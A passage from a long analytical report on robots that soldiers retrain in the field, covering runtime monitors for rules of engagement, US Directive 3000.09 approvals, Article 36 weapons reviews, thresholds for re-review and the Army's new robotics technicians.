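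### Other ways to set limits

The idea of separate software that checks a robot's actions against rules goes back at least to 2009, when Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype "ethical governor". It sits between the software that proposes an action and the machinery that carries it out. The robot can use lethal force only if the governor finds that no prohibition applies and that the rules of engagement require the attack. One prohibition protects cultural landmarks, including religious buildings, so the governor could have represented the order about the mosque. Like Ethical Control, the governor depends on accurate perception, which Arkin and colleagues assumed would eventually be possible.

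Kate Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* focuses more on the people who set the limits. It proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the advance care directives in which patients say what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Commanders would decide before deployment what an autonomous system may do, while they have time to think and consult experts. The directives are meant for operations that are too fast for people to follow, so slow that people stop paying attention, or involve many machines acting at once. To prepare, commanders would work with the system in exercises and simulations, slowing down a cyber defence or speeding up a long undersea patrol enough to judge the system's decisions.

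The two proposals fit together because a structured order could record the limits agreed on in a directive. Devitt does not specify what those limits should be. Field teaching also weakens the comparison with medicine. Commanders can responsibly authorize a system in advance because they have studied how it behaves, but a soldier who later retrains the robot may change that behaviour.

Reubenstein, in *A Trustable Autonomous Systems Lifecycle*, an undated poster from BAE Systems, proposes a "software intent specification" that "provides a behavioral envelope" for a system. The poster defines a trustable system as one that obeys the rules of engagement and implements the commander's intent. It is only a few lines long, does not explain how to write such a specification, and reports no tests. The envelope is still a useful idea because it limits everything the robot does, however the robot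 learned to do it. But a robot could stay within those limits by doing nothing, which would not fulfil the commander's intent.

### A taught skill inside an order

A unit could give the robot that learned covert driving an order with four goals: drive to the edge of the village, cross it covertly, report, and wait. The second goal would be the taught skill. As with any other goal, the only result passed back to the order would be success, failure or exception. If the robot arrives, it reports success, even if it drove along the wall of the mosque on the way.

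Ethical Control's constraints are meant to apply throughout a goal. The order about the mosque could therefore be a constraint on the crossing, but the robot would have to recognise when it was about to break the constraint, and it has no feature for mosques. If its records include this limitation, the ontology's rules would disqualify it from the mission, which is a useful result. Someone would then have to mark the mosque on the map and add a runtime monitor.

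The monitor would compare the robot's position with the marked area several times a second, whatever the taught skill was doing. It needs to step in before the robot reaches the fifty-metre limit:

distance at which to brake = limit + position error + speed × time between checks + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Suppose the robot's position can be off by 3 metres, the monitor checks twice a second and the brakes slow the robot by 1 metre per second every second. At 2 metres per second, the monitor must brake at 50 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 56 metres from the mosque. If the unit transfers the same skill to a vehicle that drives at 10 metres per second, the distance is 50 + 3 + 5 + 50 = 108 metres, so a monitor with the small robot's settings would let the larger vehicle break the rule.

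The monitor also needs a safe fallback action for the robot. Stopping is fine beside a wall but could be dangerous in the middle of a river or an open road. Most exceptions in the pirate order send the drone back for recovery, but a covert robot that did the same might drive home in full view, so the fallback needs constraints too. The monitor should also record each time it intervenes, because a robot it keeps stopping at the same corner every day has learned something that its unit should correct.

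### What a monitor cannot judge

A monitor works well for rules that depend on a yes-or-no answer the robot can measure or look up, such as whether it is inside a zone, above a speed limit or past a deadline. "Pirates attack?" in goal 35.2 is often much harder to answer. Men with rifles in a small boat speeding towards a merchant ship could be pirates, or fishermen who carry rifles for protection against pirates. Deciding whether they have hostile intent means interpreting their behaviour in light of local habits, recent attacks and their response to a warning. A classifier could estimate the probability of hostile intent, but someone would still have to decide how high it must be to justify shooting.

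Proportionality is harder still. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can help estimate the harm, but the advantage depends on the commander's plan, and there is no common unit for comparing the military value of destroying a bridge with the harm to people living beside it. Arkin's governor compared weapons and firing positions to find the least destructive option, but it took the target's military necessity as an input.

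Brutzman and Blais accept part of this limit. They think machine learning can help classify ships and boats but is unsuitable for following rules of engagement, especially where human judgement is essential. A Naval Postgraduate School list of example constraints includes "prior determination of contact's hostile intent". With that wording, a monitor only has to check that someone has already judged intent.

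The pirate order could use the same approach. In the notation of the river-crossing project, the rule would be "G(attack → approved)", meaning the drone may attack only with approval. "Approved" would need a strict definition, such as a signed message from the commander that names the boat and is less than ten minutes old. A monitor could check all of that, but not whether the commander had looked carefully at the photographs or had approved a blurred picture because the last twenty boats had been pirates.

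### When the rules change after the lesson

Rules of engagement can change while a robot keeps the same skills. In October 2017, US defense secretary James Mattis told Congress that he had removed a "proximity requirement" that had generally limited air strikes in Afghanistan to enemies close to American or Afghan forces. Without it, aircraft could attack a Taliban training camp far from any fighting.

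Suppose a drone had learned where to patrol from pilots working under the old rule. They would have stayed near friendly troops, because they could rarely strike anywhere else. If the proximity rule was a separate line in the drone's orders, an officer could delete it in minutes. If engineers had imposed it during training, as in the river-crossing project, they would have to retrain the drone. But even after the officer deleted the line, the drone would keep patrolling near friendly troops, because the pilots' habits are part of the skill it learned. Keeping rules separate from skills therefore only partly works unless the unit also records which rules the teachers followed and replaces lessons that depended on them.

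A stricter rule has to reach the robot's route planner as well as the monitor. If a commander bans vehicles within fifty metres of the mosque after the robot has learned to use the mosque's walls as cover, the monitor will enforce the ban immediately. But unless the planner also has the rule, the robot will keep choosing the same route and stopping at the boundary instead of looking for another way through the village.

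Recent American policy statements have favoured looser rules. On 30 September 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior officers that US forces would not fight with "stupid rules of engagement". He used the phrase again in March 2026 about the war with Iran. Neither statement gave a replacement rule that an engineer could put into an order, and neither could change the law of armed conflict. But a soldier who hears such a speech may start to drive more boldly, and a robot that learns from that soldier will become bolder too. If the rules are in a separate file, the robot's limits at least stay the same until someone with authority issues a new version.

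The new version then has to reach every robot. Brutzman and colleagues propose digital signatures, so that a robot can verify who issued an order, and a shared log that would reveal missing messages. Both would help investigators establish which rules a robot had at the time of an incident, but they don't help a robot that is out of radio contact when a commander tightens the rules. An order's permissions could expire at a set time, after which the robot would have to follow the strictest rules it holds until it hears from its commander.

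## Approving a weapon that keeps learning: Directive 3000.09 and legal reviews

An expiry date can stop a robot from following old orders, but not from using a skill that has changed since officials approved the robot. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on approving armed robots, sets out who must approve an autonomous weapon, what tests the weapon must pass and when a changed version must go through the process again. These procedures suit a weapon that engineers finish before handing it over. If a soldier can change the weapon's behaviour in an afternoon, it is less clear what the officials have approved.

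### Which version applies

The Department of Defense issued the first version of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012 and replaced it on 25 January 2023. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, calls the new version the first major update.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered another update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defense secretary, 90 days to issue it and called for a review every year. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the latest public text is still the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, which may contain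 rules that are not public.

Michael Horowitz, the former official in charge of the 2023 rewrite of Directive 3000.09, told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the drafters meant the directive to adapt to new technologies. Much of that flexibility comes from words such as "appropriate" and "substantially", which officials have to interpret case by case.

### Human judgement

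The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They may exercise this judgment beforehand, by deciding where to send the weapon and for how long. A person need not approve every shot, although a defense official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once switched on, and provides a way to approve such weapons.

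That kind of judgement depends on knowing how the weapon will behave. The Department of Defense therefore requires training that teaches commanders a system's capabilities and limits. But a commander who trained with a robot in March may misjudge it in June if a corporal has retrained it in between.

The directive also requires weapons to complete engagements in a way "consistent with commander and operator intentions", but the two don't always match. In Shattuck's study, trained officers often failed to act as their commander intended, and a robot taught by its operator may learn the operator's interpretation of that intent. The directive defines an unintended engagement partly by commander's intent, so a strike could match what the operator wanted and still count as unintended.

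The American, British and NATO standards are all worded too generally to establish how much a weapon may change before someone must reassess it. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the American wording with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

### Who has to approve

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are part of both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The deputy secretary can waive the requirement in cases of urgent military need. The defence act for fiscal 2026 includes a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons, according to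 the Institute for Law & AI.

Semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, do not need this senior review. Neither do certain supervised defences, such as those that protect a base from a sudden missile attack. A semi-autonomous weapon can find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator and choose when to fire, as long as the operator selects the targets. The operator may select a particular formation of tanks but not a whole model of tank. If a soldier taught a semi-autonomous weapon to attack anything resembling the tank in a photograph, the weapon would no longer be semi-autonomous.

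A modified autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon and so put it outside the scope of the approval. The wording of the first approval therefore matters as much as the size of the change. If officials approved one fixed set of learned weights, almost any lesson could fall outside the scope, but if they approved a weapon that learns its routes from soldiers, almost no driving lesson would.

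One Department of Defense rule comes close to addressing field teaching. It requires combatant commanders to ensure that nobody modifies an exempt weapon to operate outside the exemptions without specific approval. But a combatant commander oversees a whole region or a worldwide function such as special operations, and will not hear that a platoon has taught its robot something new unless someone has a duty to report it.

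### When a lesson counts as a change

The directive does not mention machine learning by name. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives it as an example of something that could alter a weapon's operating state and so require new tests. That reading is sensible, but it is the Service's interpretation and depends on how "operating state" is defined.

The Department of Defense requires "appropriate" verification and testing of "any further changes" made after a weapon's initial operational tests, to ensure that critical safety features still work. Each new or revised operating state needs additional tests tailored to it. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require new operational tests of the whole system. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent testing office, decides how these rules apply.

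The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". If the army armed the covert-driving robot and its status included its ten learned weights, every takeover would put it in a new state, and testers would have to examine it after each 30 seconds of retraining. If an operating state means a mode such as "patrolling" or "tracking", the robot could relearn all ten weights without entering a new one. The phrase "any further changes" would still cover the retraining, but the "appropriate" test might be a short automated check that the brakes and the weapon's safety catch still work, which would not detect that the robot now drives along the mosque wall.

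The directive also requires developers to show, before fielding, that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Field teaching should help a robot meet this requirement, because soldiers can correct the robot by taking the controls. But soldiers can introduce unintended behaviour just as quickly, and the directive does not specify who may do the reprogramming.

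The directive's definition of "failure" lists possible causes, including human error, coding errors, jamming and unanticipated situations. As Human Rights Watch (2023) points out, the list repeats one from 2012. A robot that correctly learns a bad lesson is hard to place on that list, because the software has worked as designed and the teacher may have made a good decision for the moment, as the soldier who avoided the patrol did.

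### Article 36 and the American reviews

Lawyers separately examine whether a weapon is lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when the party studies, develops, acquires or adopts such a weapon, means or method. Each state organises its own reviews and does not have to publish the results.

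The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so Article 36 does not bind it as a treaty obligation. American weapons reviews began with a Pentagon instruction in 1974, three years before the protocol, and now rest on Defense Department directives on acquisition and the law of war. Directive 3000.09 also requires a legal review of the "intended acquisition, procurement, or modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

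"Modification" could include teaching, but "intended" makes that reading less certain. An engineer who installs new targeting software intends to modify a weapon, but a soldier who takes the controls to steer past a fallen tree may intend only that, even if the robot learns from the maneuver.

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual directs lawyers reviewing a weapon to three main questions: whether a specific rule bans it, whether it is calculated to cause superfluous injury, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate. For a machine gun on a robot, the answers will usually be the same however the robot drives. On this approach, the law on targeting governs how soldiers use the gun, and most lessons taught to the robot would give a weapons reviewer nothing new to consider.

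That division works less well when software makes choices that a soldier would otherwise make. Whether an autonomous weapon can distinguish a combatant from a farmer depends on its sensors and software, so a reviewer has to know how the weapon will behave where the army plans to use it. If that behaviour changes, the evidence behind the review may no longer apply. The legal scholar Tim McFarland and the engineer Zena Assaad examined this problem in a 2023 paper on "in situ learning", in which a weapon keeps learning on the battlefield.

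### Limits, repeated reviews or no learning

One answer is to review the weapon once and limit what it may learn. The American directive allows this in principle, because a change within the scope of an approval does not need another senior review. France's Defence Ethics Committee took a similar position in 2021, opposing lethal weapons that can change their own operating rules beyond a set framework. The US Food and Drug Administration has a more detailed model for medical devices. It lets a manufacturer seek advance approval for a plan that lists future changes to a device's AI software and explains how the manufacturer will test them.

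Limits work best when a reviewer can understand what a lesson changes. The Army and University of Texas robot could choose only speed limits and safety margins within ranges engineers had set, so a lawyer could consider the most dangerous combination in advance. Limits on the ten covert-driving weights would be harder to judge, because a reviewer cannot tell from a cap on "near wall" which walls the robot will drive along or who lives behind them.

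A second answer is to review the weapon again after each material change. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommends this in its 2006 guide to weapons reviews, which covers existing weapons when a modification alters their function and weapons modified after passing a review. Damian Copeland, an Australian military lawyer, proposes in a 2024 book that reviewers concentrate on functions the law of armed conflict regulates, such as identifying and attacking targets. They would then not have to review every software update, but they would probably pay little attention to what a robot is taught about driving.

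Repeated review is slow if many changes qualify. Suppose an army has 40 learning vehicles, each vehicle gets three lessons a week, and each review takes one lawyer a day. The army would need 24 lawyers working five days a week. If only one lesson in 20 counted as material, two lawyers could manage, but someone would first have to sort the lessons, and a dangerous lesson wrongly sorted as immaterial would not reach the lawyers.

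The third answer is to forbid learning after fielding. The ICRC comes close to this for some weapons. Since 2021, it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon that keeps changing its targeting on the battlefield would be hard to defend under that standard. The proposed ban is compatible with the ICRC's recommendation to review modified weapons again, because a state can conduct the new review and still reject the weapon as too unpredictable.

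A complete ban on learning in the field would make approval simpler, since the tested weapon and the fielded weapon would be the same. But a robot that got stuck at a ford would keep getting stuck there. One compromise is to let soldiers record lessons during operations but apply them only after the unit has tested them. The 40 vehicles could then receive one tested version a month instead of producing 120 untested variations a week. Soldiers facing a new enemy tactic might not be willing to wait that long.

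### Testing guidance since 2019

In 2019, the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, warned that systems that keep learning would need to be certified repeatedly, not just once before fielding. The announcement of the river-crossing project later quoted this warning.

The board also proposed five ethical principles for AI, which the Pentagon adopted in February 2020 and the directive now repeats. The "reliable" principle calls for testing AI within well-defined uses "across their entire life cycles". The "traceable" principle calls for auditable data sources, which for a taught robot include soldiers' drives and takeovers. The principles support retesting and record-keeping, but they include no method for certifying a robot whose behavior changed only hours earlier.

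More recent guidance has moved towards repeated testing. A Pentagon guidebook from February 2025 treats testing as work that continues throughout an AI-enabled system's life. In June 2026, the White House gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI to two presidential advisers before publication. The government may keep some of the methods classified. No public version appears to have followed the October deadline.

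The same memorandum's rules for contractors come close to addressing changes made by teaching. They require the government to ensure that no company or adversary can "materially modify" an AI system that US forces depend on without federal knowledge and approval. The requirement does not cover soldiers, so a corporal could alter a robot in ways its manufacturer could not without approval. The memorandum also calls for AI to be steerable, which it defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. A field-taught robot is highly steerable, but the definition does not specify whose objectives it should pursue.

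Testing practice lags behind the guidance. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The review found that the Defense Department's test policies did not fully match leading practices such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting users' feedback as a product develops. These practices are basic requirements for testing a robot that users can retrain.

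In October 2026, the GAO reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent the department, and some were at an early stage. Still, Directive 3000.09 requires a monitoring regime for changes in a weapon's surroundings, inputs and use before the department fields any weapon that needs senior review. The Pentagon division that helps teach staff about responsible AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February.

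The office that decides how to retest changed weapons has also shrunk. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that left the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation with 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. In January 2026, Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", NPR reports. This is a serious argument if an enemy is fielding better weapons. But it depends on knowing that those impacts are small, and after a weapon has learned something new, only monitoring or testing can show that.

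Congress may turn some of the policy into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The bill emphasises human judgement and responsibility while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. According to NOTUS, it would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its safety testing. An incident report would be more useful if it listed the lessons the weapon had received since its last test.

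### Learning weapons in the Geneva talks

In 2019, states adopted 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The principles repeat the duty to review new weapons and call for risk assessment during design, development, testing and deployment, so assessment should continue after a weapon leaves the factory. But they are not binding and do not specify what kind of learning would require a new review.

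China has been more explicit about learning. In papers to the talks in 2018 and 2022, it listed five characteristics of the weapons it considers unacceptable. One is "evolution", meaning that a device learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect. The other four are lethality, full autonomy, indiscriminate effects and having no way to stop the weapon once it starts. If a ban covered only weapons with all five, an army could avoid it by fitting an off switch, however much the weapon learned.

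A group of government experts has worked on a draft text that could become the basis for a treaty, and in September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from it. The group's work was due to go to the convention's review conference in November 2026. As of early December, the conference appears to have produced no agreed rule on weapons that learn in service. The convention works by consensus, so a rule would need the support of the states developing these weapons.

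### Three lessons and three thresholds

Suppose one soldier teaches covert driving to an unarmed scout robot, and another teaches it to an armed robot whose operator selects every target. A third lesson changes what the armed robot's camera watches and tracks, perhaps because the operator keeps rating pictures of pickup trucks as useful. Current U.S. rules would treat the three lessons roughly as follows.

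| Taught change | Does Directive 3000.09 apply? | New senior review? | New tests under the directive? | New legal review? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unarmed robot drives covertly | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Armed robot drives covertly | Yes | No, while the operator selects targets | Yes, if "appropriate" | Disputed |
| Armed robot changes what it watches and tracks | Yes | No, while the operator selects targets | Yes, if "appropriate" | Disputed, with a stronger case |

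The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so the first lesson needs no approval under it. Other safety rules and the commander's orders still apply. A state bound by Article 36 might ask whether a scout that finds targets for artillery is a "means of warfare", but few lawyers would reopen a weapons review because the scout started driving closer to walls.

John Rogers of the covert-driving trials expected robots to share what they learn, which would make the exclusion a problem. A soldier could teach an unarmed robot without any weapons approval, and the unit could then copy the lesson to an armed one. Copying would change the armed robot as much as teaching it directly, so it should trigger the tests for a changed weapon, even if it happens automatically overnight.

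The second lesson leaves the gun and the targeting software alone, so a lawyer who reviews only those would see no change. But it changes where the gun goes. Suppose the approved robot drove down the middle of the road and usually spotted people 300 metres away. After learning to hug walls, it meets them at corners, 40 metres away. If the robot drives at 2 metres per second and a person walks towards it at 1.5, they approach each other at 3.5 metres per second:

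time before they meet = distance ÷ closing speed

The operator used to have about 86 seconds (300 ÷ 3.5) to decide whether the person was a threat, and now has about 11. The weapon is still semi-autonomous because the operator still selects every target, but the driving lesson has removed most of the time for human judgement. It may also have moved the robot next to people's houses, which fire aimed at the robot could hit. A threshold based only on targeting software would miss both effects.

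For an autonomous weapon, the same lesson might require a new senior review. An official could argue that the intended operating environment has substantially changed, because the weapon was approved for open roads and would now operate in narrow alleys. The unit could reply that the alleys are in the same village and the robot was always free to enter them. The outcome would depend on how precisely the original approval described the environment.

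With the third lesson, the robot influences whom the operator considers attacking. The Department of Defense allows a semi-autonomous weapon to track potential targets and point them out, provided the operator keeps control over selecting them. Suppose the robot shows its operator 100 vehicles a day, and the operator mistakes 2 per cent of the civilian pickups for military vehicles. Before the lesson, ten of the 100 are civilian pickups, so the operator makes an average of one such mistake every five days. After the lesson, 60 are civilian pickups and the average rises to six, although the operator's error rate and the weapon's official category have not changed.

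There is a good argument that teaching a robot to show its operator more pickups does not make it a new weapon. Soldiers constantly tell scouts and drone crews what to look for, and lawyers don't review binoculars again when a sergeant points them at a different road. Seeing more pickups may also help the operator catch an enemy who had been using them. The comparison is weaker if the operator doesn't know about the lesson. That operator may think the robot is showing a fair sample and conclude that enemy pickups are everywhere, whereas a sergeant who has told a scout to watch for pickups expects to hear about a lot of them.

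Experts disagree about how far the definition of an autonomous weapon should extend. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours an update. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, was published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. They want the definition to include software that commands other weapons, because the decision to strike may be made in that software and not in the drone. Their proposed definition covers software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which would exclude the third lesson. But they also write that it would cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", and software that chooses what the operator sees could easily fit that description.

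Small lessons make any threshold harder to apply. Suppose an army reviews a robot when one of its weights changes by more than 5 per cent, and each lesson raises the weight by 2 per cent. If the army compares each version with the previous one, it never reviews the robot, even after 50 lessons have raised the weight to 2.7 times its original value. Comparing each version with the one officials approved would trigger a review at the third lesson. The directive's wording supports this second method, because it compares a modified weapon with the "previously approved" one.

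The size of a change in a weight is a poor guide to its importance. In the forest track patrol example, one takeover changed two costs by 0.6 each, enough to send the robot into scrub that might have been mined. A larger change could make no difference if the best route stayed the same. It would be better to base the threshold on what the robot does, whom it could endanger and how much time the operator has to intervene. Testers can measure all three by running the old and new versions in the same situations.

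Someone still has to decide whether a measured difference is "substantial". The June 2026 memorandum leaves accountability for AI with the military chain of command, not outside regulators, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes in its introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. A commander who needs the robot tomorrow would then have a strong reason to call the lesson minor, and the lawyer or tester who could disagree may never know the lesson took place.

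## Who may teach a robot and who answers for it: the Army's robotics technicians

The US Army has started training soldiers who could tell a lawyer or tester what a unit's robots have learned. Its first ten robotics technicians (job code 390A) graduated at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, on 2 October 2026. They are warrant officers, technical specialists who rank between sergeants and lieutenants.

### What the technicians may change

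The graduates spent 19 weeks learning AI skills, coding and the use of ground vehicles, drones, sensors and electronic-warfare equipment (Lawrence, *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators*, 2026). They also had to build drones that navigate without GPS or radio signals (Fletcher, *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*, 2026). In a final exercise, they designed, printed and coded a robotic system under "tactical field conditions" (Slayton, *Hundreds of soldiers transfer to newly created jobs in robotics and space*, 2026).

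These skills would let a technician change almost any part of a robot. Soldier Systems' *US Army Opens Recruiting for Robotics Warrant Officer MOS* lists the job's duties, which include "engineering and fabricating" robots to solve tactical problems and managing their sensors and "kinetic" payloads, meaning weapons.

The Army does not appear to have published a list of the software its robotics technicians may alter. The recruiting notice and the press reports don't name anyone who must approve a change or test the robot afterwards, and they don't mention teaching by demonstration. A soldier who can program a drone to navigate could probably learn to retrain one from recorded drives, but it would be a guess to say the Army expects this.

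The technicians' stated role is to advise commanders of brigades and of groups, which are the special forces equivalent of brigades. Michael Updike, who designed the programme, told Lawrence that headquarters "from the brigade level and up" didn't understand how to integrate robots into operations. A brigade has several thousand soldiers, so its technician may be far from the corporal who takes the controls when a robot gets stuck.

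The same school teaches operators and integrators separately. *Forging Overmatch* (Wasickanin, 2026) describes an 18-week integrators' course whose first class graduated in May. Operators pilot, deploy and maintain robots, while integrators know enough about the technology to "disassemble, modify, and reconstruct" them. These jobs are no longer separate when a robot learns from takeovers, because an operator who steers it around a puddle is also modifying it.

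In a 1 October memo, Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered the Army to add robotics technician posts in "all applicable Army units", Demarest reports in *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (2026). The memo also creates a command for autonomous systems but does not name a leader, Scanlon notes in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). The ten graduates will start in special operations units. Task & Purpose's *The Army is planning for a new robotics technician MOS* describes an earlier plan to eventually open the job to recruits with no military experience.

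Operators will greatly outnumber technicians for some years. The Army trains about 30 drone specialists a week, according to Nieberg's *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school* (2026). At that rate, it would train 570 in the 19 weeks it took to train ten robotics technicians.

### Teaching the command post

The Army has already had to decide who may teach a machine by demonstration. In the summer of 2010, it began fielding a learning system inside Command Post of the Future, the map-based software that its headquarters used for following events and planning operations. Myers, Kolojejchick and colleagues describe in *Learning by Demonstration for a Collaborative Planning Environment* (2012) how SRI International, a Californian research institute, and the contractor General Dynamics built the learning system from an earlier DARPA project.

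Staff officers spent much of their time on repetitive clicking. After an event such as the loss of an aircraft, someone had to make a "storyboard", a visual summary with a map, key details and recommended actions. Laying out the template alone could take many minutes. With the new software, a user could lay out the template once while the system recorded each action, and the system then turned the recording into a procedure for similar events.

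The software generalised by tracking the inputs and outputs of each action. Suppose an officer opens a report on a downed helicopter and centres a new map on the crash site. Because the location came from the report, the software replaces it with "the location in the report", so the procedure also works for a report on a roadside bomb. If the officer repeats the steps for three nearby units, the software infers a loop that covers every unit in the list. It can also infer links that the officer never showed, such as which report fields supplied the words of a typed message.

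One demonstration usually fits several procedures. The officer may send the storyboard to Captain Lee because Lee is on duty that night or because Lee always receives storyboards. The engineers had not designed the system to learn from a single example, but users were generally unwilling to give more. The software therefore chose between explanations by fixed preferences, such as using information it already had before asking the user for more. Like the hand-picked features in the covert-driving trials, these preferences were engineers' guesses about what people usually mean.

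The result was a list of steps, which is much easier to read than ten learned weights. SRI developed an editor that displayed a procedure, detected mistakes in a user's changes and suggested fixes. *How to Serve Soup* (Gervasio, Haines and colleagues, 2011) describes a related system that let people switch between demonstrating and editing. Previously, they had to finish the demonstration before they could edit.

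In the first fielded version, ordinary users could run procedures from a shared library, but only a small team of trained "Library builders", mostly field support and training staff, could create or change them. Myers and colleagues found this decision difficult because they wanted everyone to be able to teach, but a badly taught procedure might damage important data or disrupt the system. Users also changed posts often and learned mostly from colleagues, so few understood what a procedure might do once it ran by itself. Myers's team later delivered an editor and automatic safeguards for the next release, and hoped eventually to let all users teach.

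Sharing procedures between units was harder than the developers had expected, because a procedure learned in one headquarters referred to that headquarters' own records, such as its table of significant events. Adapting a complex procedure for another unit required "deep knowledge of both the author's intent and the unit's data configuration". A robot's lesson also depends on local conditions, but a learned weight contains no reference to them that a new unit could find and replace.

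Users liked the system, but the evidence that it improved their work is weaker. *Learning By Demonstration to Support Military Planning and Decision Making* (Garvey, Gervasio and colleagues, 2009) concluded from tests of the prototype that soldiers could use it effectively. In May 2010, a unit tried the system during three weeks of exercises at the National Training Center in California. The Army concluded from questionnaires that the system sometimes cut hours of work to minutes, but the trial had no comparison group, and the unit had helped to build the library.

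In *The Impact of Automated Cognitive Assistants on Situational Awareness*, Fischer compared how 12 officers performed with and without the learning assistant. With it, they averaged 67 instead of 59 on quizzes about the situation and submitted their work 47 seconds sooner, but neither difference was statistically significant. Twelve people are too few to detect anything but a large effect.

The restriction on teaching slowed changes less than one might expect. Units could get a change in days or weeks, compared with about 18 months for an ordinary software release. That was fast enough to cause great excitement at a headquarters, but a platoon whose robot won't cross a ditch may not be able to wait days.

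### Operator, technician or commander

An army could let any operator teach a robot, reserve teaching for trained technicians, or require a commander to approve each lesson.

| Who decides | Likely delay | What the unit gains | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any operator | Under a minute | The robot adapts during the mission | Nobody else knows, and the operator may not realise what else the lesson changed |
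| Trained technician | Hours to days | Someone can test for side effects | There are few technicians, and they may not know why the operator stepped in |
| Commander | Days, or longer if the commander is busy | The person responsible for the mission decides | The commander may sign without understanding the change |

Suppose one brigade owns the 40 vehicles from the legal-review example, which together are taught 120 lessons a week. A technician who spends half an hour testing each lesson needs 60 hours a week. A commander who spends five minutes on each needs ten hours, and five minutes is hardly enough to find out what a lesson does. Signing off after so short a review would make the commander look responsible without giving them much control.

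A better arrangement would combine the three. An operator's lesson could apply only to the robot that received it and expire at the end of the mission. A technician would have to approve any lesson the unit wanted to keep or copy to other robots. The commander would decide only on lessons that take a robot closer to civilians or change how an armed robot behaves. If the unit wanted to keep 20 of the 120 lessons and three of those needed the commander, the technician would spend ten hours a week reviewing the 20, and the commander could spend 20 minutes on each of the three. An operator's bad lesson could still do harm for the rest of a mission, so engineers would also have to limit what operators can change.

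Nobody should approve a lesson they taught a robot themselves, but that rule will be difficult to follow in a brigade with a single technician. The Army also has software technicians, and the U.S. Army's *Army Software Factory NCOs become warrant officers* reports that they get 12 months of training. The Army is creating AI officers too, whose tasks include fielding and managing robots, according to the U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers*. A software technician or an AI officer could check a robotics technician's work, if the Army made clear whose decision was final.

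Someone also needs the authority to undo lessons, because an operator who has spent a week correcting a robot may be reluctant to admit that it needs a reset. In *PAL Boot Camp*, Lange, Carlin and colleagues (2007) studied how the Navy might prepare an assistant that learns after deployment. They expected performance to drop at first, because teaching the assistant takes longer than doing the task alone. Most users would then either see an improvement or give up. In the worst case, which they called "disaster", the assistant never improves but the user keeps trying to use it, and performance continues to fall.

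### What the law expects of each person

Army doctrine makes commanders responsible for everything their units do, but criminal responsibility is narrower. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a military commander is guilty of subordinates' crimes if:

- the commander had effective control over them, and the crimes resulted from a failure to exercise that control properly
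- the commander "knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" about the crimes
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop them, or to report them for investigation.

The United States has not joined the court, but the Army's 1956 manual on land warfare already held commanders responsible for war crimes they knew or should have known about.

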